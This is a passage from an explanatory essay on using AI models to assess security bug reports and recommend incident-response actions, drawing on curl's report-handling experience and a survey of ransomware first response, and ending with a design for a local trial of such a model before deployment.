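
Since then, the usual problem has been reports of real bugs wrongly labelled as vulnerabilities. According to the slides, AI is very good at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. Stenberg describes reports in which a model has combined curl's options in ways that real applications are unlikely to use. A polished report of this kind takes longer to assess than an obvious fabrication, sometimes days.

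Claude Mythos Preview made the same mistake in May. Its scan of curl's code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. Three of the others were limitations that the documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan was still useful because it also described about twenty bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

curl's experience suggests where to draw the line when closing reports. A program can return a report that names a non-existent function, as one of the fabricated SQLite records did, or whose attack code fails. The reporter needs a way to object, because a real flaw may come with a misspelt function name. Deciding whether a real bug threatens anybody's security is a different kind of task, and it is the one on which the reports most often go wrong.

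The experts are not always certain either. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, one of his weekly e-mails, describes how he confirmed a vulnerability one Friday afternoon, then withdrew the decision and called it just a bug. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows for such changes of mind. A person acknowledges each report, and the team explains every rejection. For reports handled in public, anyone with a convincing argument can ask the team to reassess the severity level.

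Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked for reports of Low and Medium severity to be filed in public, where more people can help, while High and Critical ones stay private. A reporter could publish a serious flaw by mistake, but Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem. The policy is sensible because, when nearly everyone exaggerates, the team can mostly trust a claim of Low severity even though it learns little from a claim of High severity. Before an organisation relies on a model's Low ratings, it has to measure how often that model underrates serious flaws.

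### Recommending a defence and applying it

Somebody may act on a recommended defence within minutes, and some actions cannot be undone. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, September 2026), a survey of research on incident response, considers police officers with little technical training who are the first to arrive after a cyberattack. If an officer switches off a computer infected with ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, the computer loses everything in its working memory, possibly including the keys needed to recover the files.

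Sleeba C and Nath asked DeepSeek in several wordings whether to switch off a computer infected with ransomware. Of the five answers they print, three advised switching it off and two advised against it. Five selected answers from one model cannot give an error rate. Official guidance also conflicts, with some agencies recommending an immediate shutdown to stop the ransomware from spreading and others recommending disconnecting the computer from the network first. But an officer who asked only once would not know that a slightly different question could produce the opposite advice.

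One remedy in the survey is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. In this example, the most common answer, by three to two, would be to switch the computer off, which Sleeba C and Nath consider wrong. Disagreement between the answers is more useful as a signal to call an expert.

The survey favours assistants that retrieve approved procedures and guide the officer step by step. It describes autonomous agents as less suitable because they need complete logs and other technical records that many organisations do not keep. An assistant can still retrieve the wrong passage, so the survey also calls for human oversight. An ordinary accuracy score counts a wrong technique number and a command that destroys evidence as one error each. The survey recommends new tests that take account of lost evidence and legal procedure, and that use the vague questions a non-specialist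 would ask.

Disconnecting a computer from the network is much easier to undo than switching it off, so an organisation might let software disconnect an ordinary office laptop automatically. But disconnecting a hospital's patient records system could do more harm than the attack. Permission should therefore depend on the machine as well as the action.

Patches need similar limits because many AI-written patches stop the known crash but leave the flaw open or break something else. Installing the vendor's own update, such as version 5.3.8 of Snipe-IT, is better suited to automation than applying a patch written by a model. The automation tool can install the update on a copy of the system first, run the organisation's tests, keep a backup and restore the old version if something fails. Restoring the old version may not recover data that the faulty one has already changed, so a person should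 approve any update that alters stored records.

### The case for handing over more

Human review is also slow, inconsistent and sometimes absent. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them and worried about his colleagues' health. The team stopped accepting reports for all of July to recover.

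The right comparison for a model is the process it would replace, not a team of experts with unlimited time. In some settings, the alternative may be no assessment at all. Sleeba C and Nath cite research on England and Wales in which about 87 per cent of reported cybercrimes were closed immediately without investigation. A model that misses 10 per cent of urgent cases would be much better than a process that leaves most of them unexamined.

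Models also find things that people miss. Stenberg writes that when human reviewers can see no more problems in a complicated change to curl's code, AI review tools often find one or two. Some of these comments are wrong, but a developer can dismiss them quickly and the human review still takes place, so using a model as an additional reviewer is one of the safest forms of automation.

Ignoring the queue is also risky. On 15 September, the curl team received a report of a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with the company's new scanner. The team confirmed it within hours, rated it High and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six. According to Stenberg, that release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities. The month without reports in the summer caused no known harm, but a report like this one arriving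 then would have had to wait until August.

These arguments support automating more of the work around a decision, such as removing duplicates, building the software, running the attack code and collecting the relevant documentation. They give less support for letting a model close reports about real bugs, because a higher volume of reports does not improve the model's judgement of security context. A team with too few reviewers may still have to leave many findings unread. It should keep those findings open at the bottom of a ranked list, regularly review a sample and move findings up if it learns of an attack.

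### A local trial before deployment

Published error rates come from other organisations' cases, and often from older models, so a team should test the exact system that it plans to use. For a few weeks, the model can work alongside the existing process without affecting any decisions. The trial should include the following:

- **Recent cases.** Use reports from after the model's knowledge cutoff, including ones that the team rejected. Leave out CVE numbers, and block web search from finding the published answers.
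- **Independent labels.** Ask two people to assess each case before they see the model's answer, then have them settle their differences. Record how often they disagreed at first, because nobody can expect the model to agree with them more closely than they agree with each other.
- **Signed errors by severity level.** A single average could hide underrated Critical flaws, so calculate one for each level. Count missed urgent cases separately.
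- **Results by date.** Compare older and newer cases that come with similar amounts of information. Otherwise a difference in the evidence may look like an effect of the model's age.
- **Expert review of mitigations.** Mix the model's recommendations with those of human analysts and hide who wrote them. Ask experts whether each one would stop the attack, what it might break and whether the team could reverse it.
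- **Different wordings.** Put the same case to the model in several ways, including the way a hurried non-specialist would describe it.
- **Total working time.** Include the time that people spend checking and correcting the model, and compare the total with the time the existing process takes.

The trial needs enough urgent cases to reveal misses. A model that misses 10 per cent of urgent cases has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of missing none in a trial with 20 of them. To be 95 per cent confident that the model misses fewer than 5 per cent, the team would need 59 urgent cases and no misses, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If a fifth of all cases are urgent, the team would need to label about 300 cases.

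The team can then choose a threshold based on its own results and its estimate of the harm that delay causes. It should repeat the trial whenever the model, the prompt or the retrieval system changes. Each repeat should include some old cases, so that the results are comparable, and some new ones, because the old answers may be in a newer model's training data.
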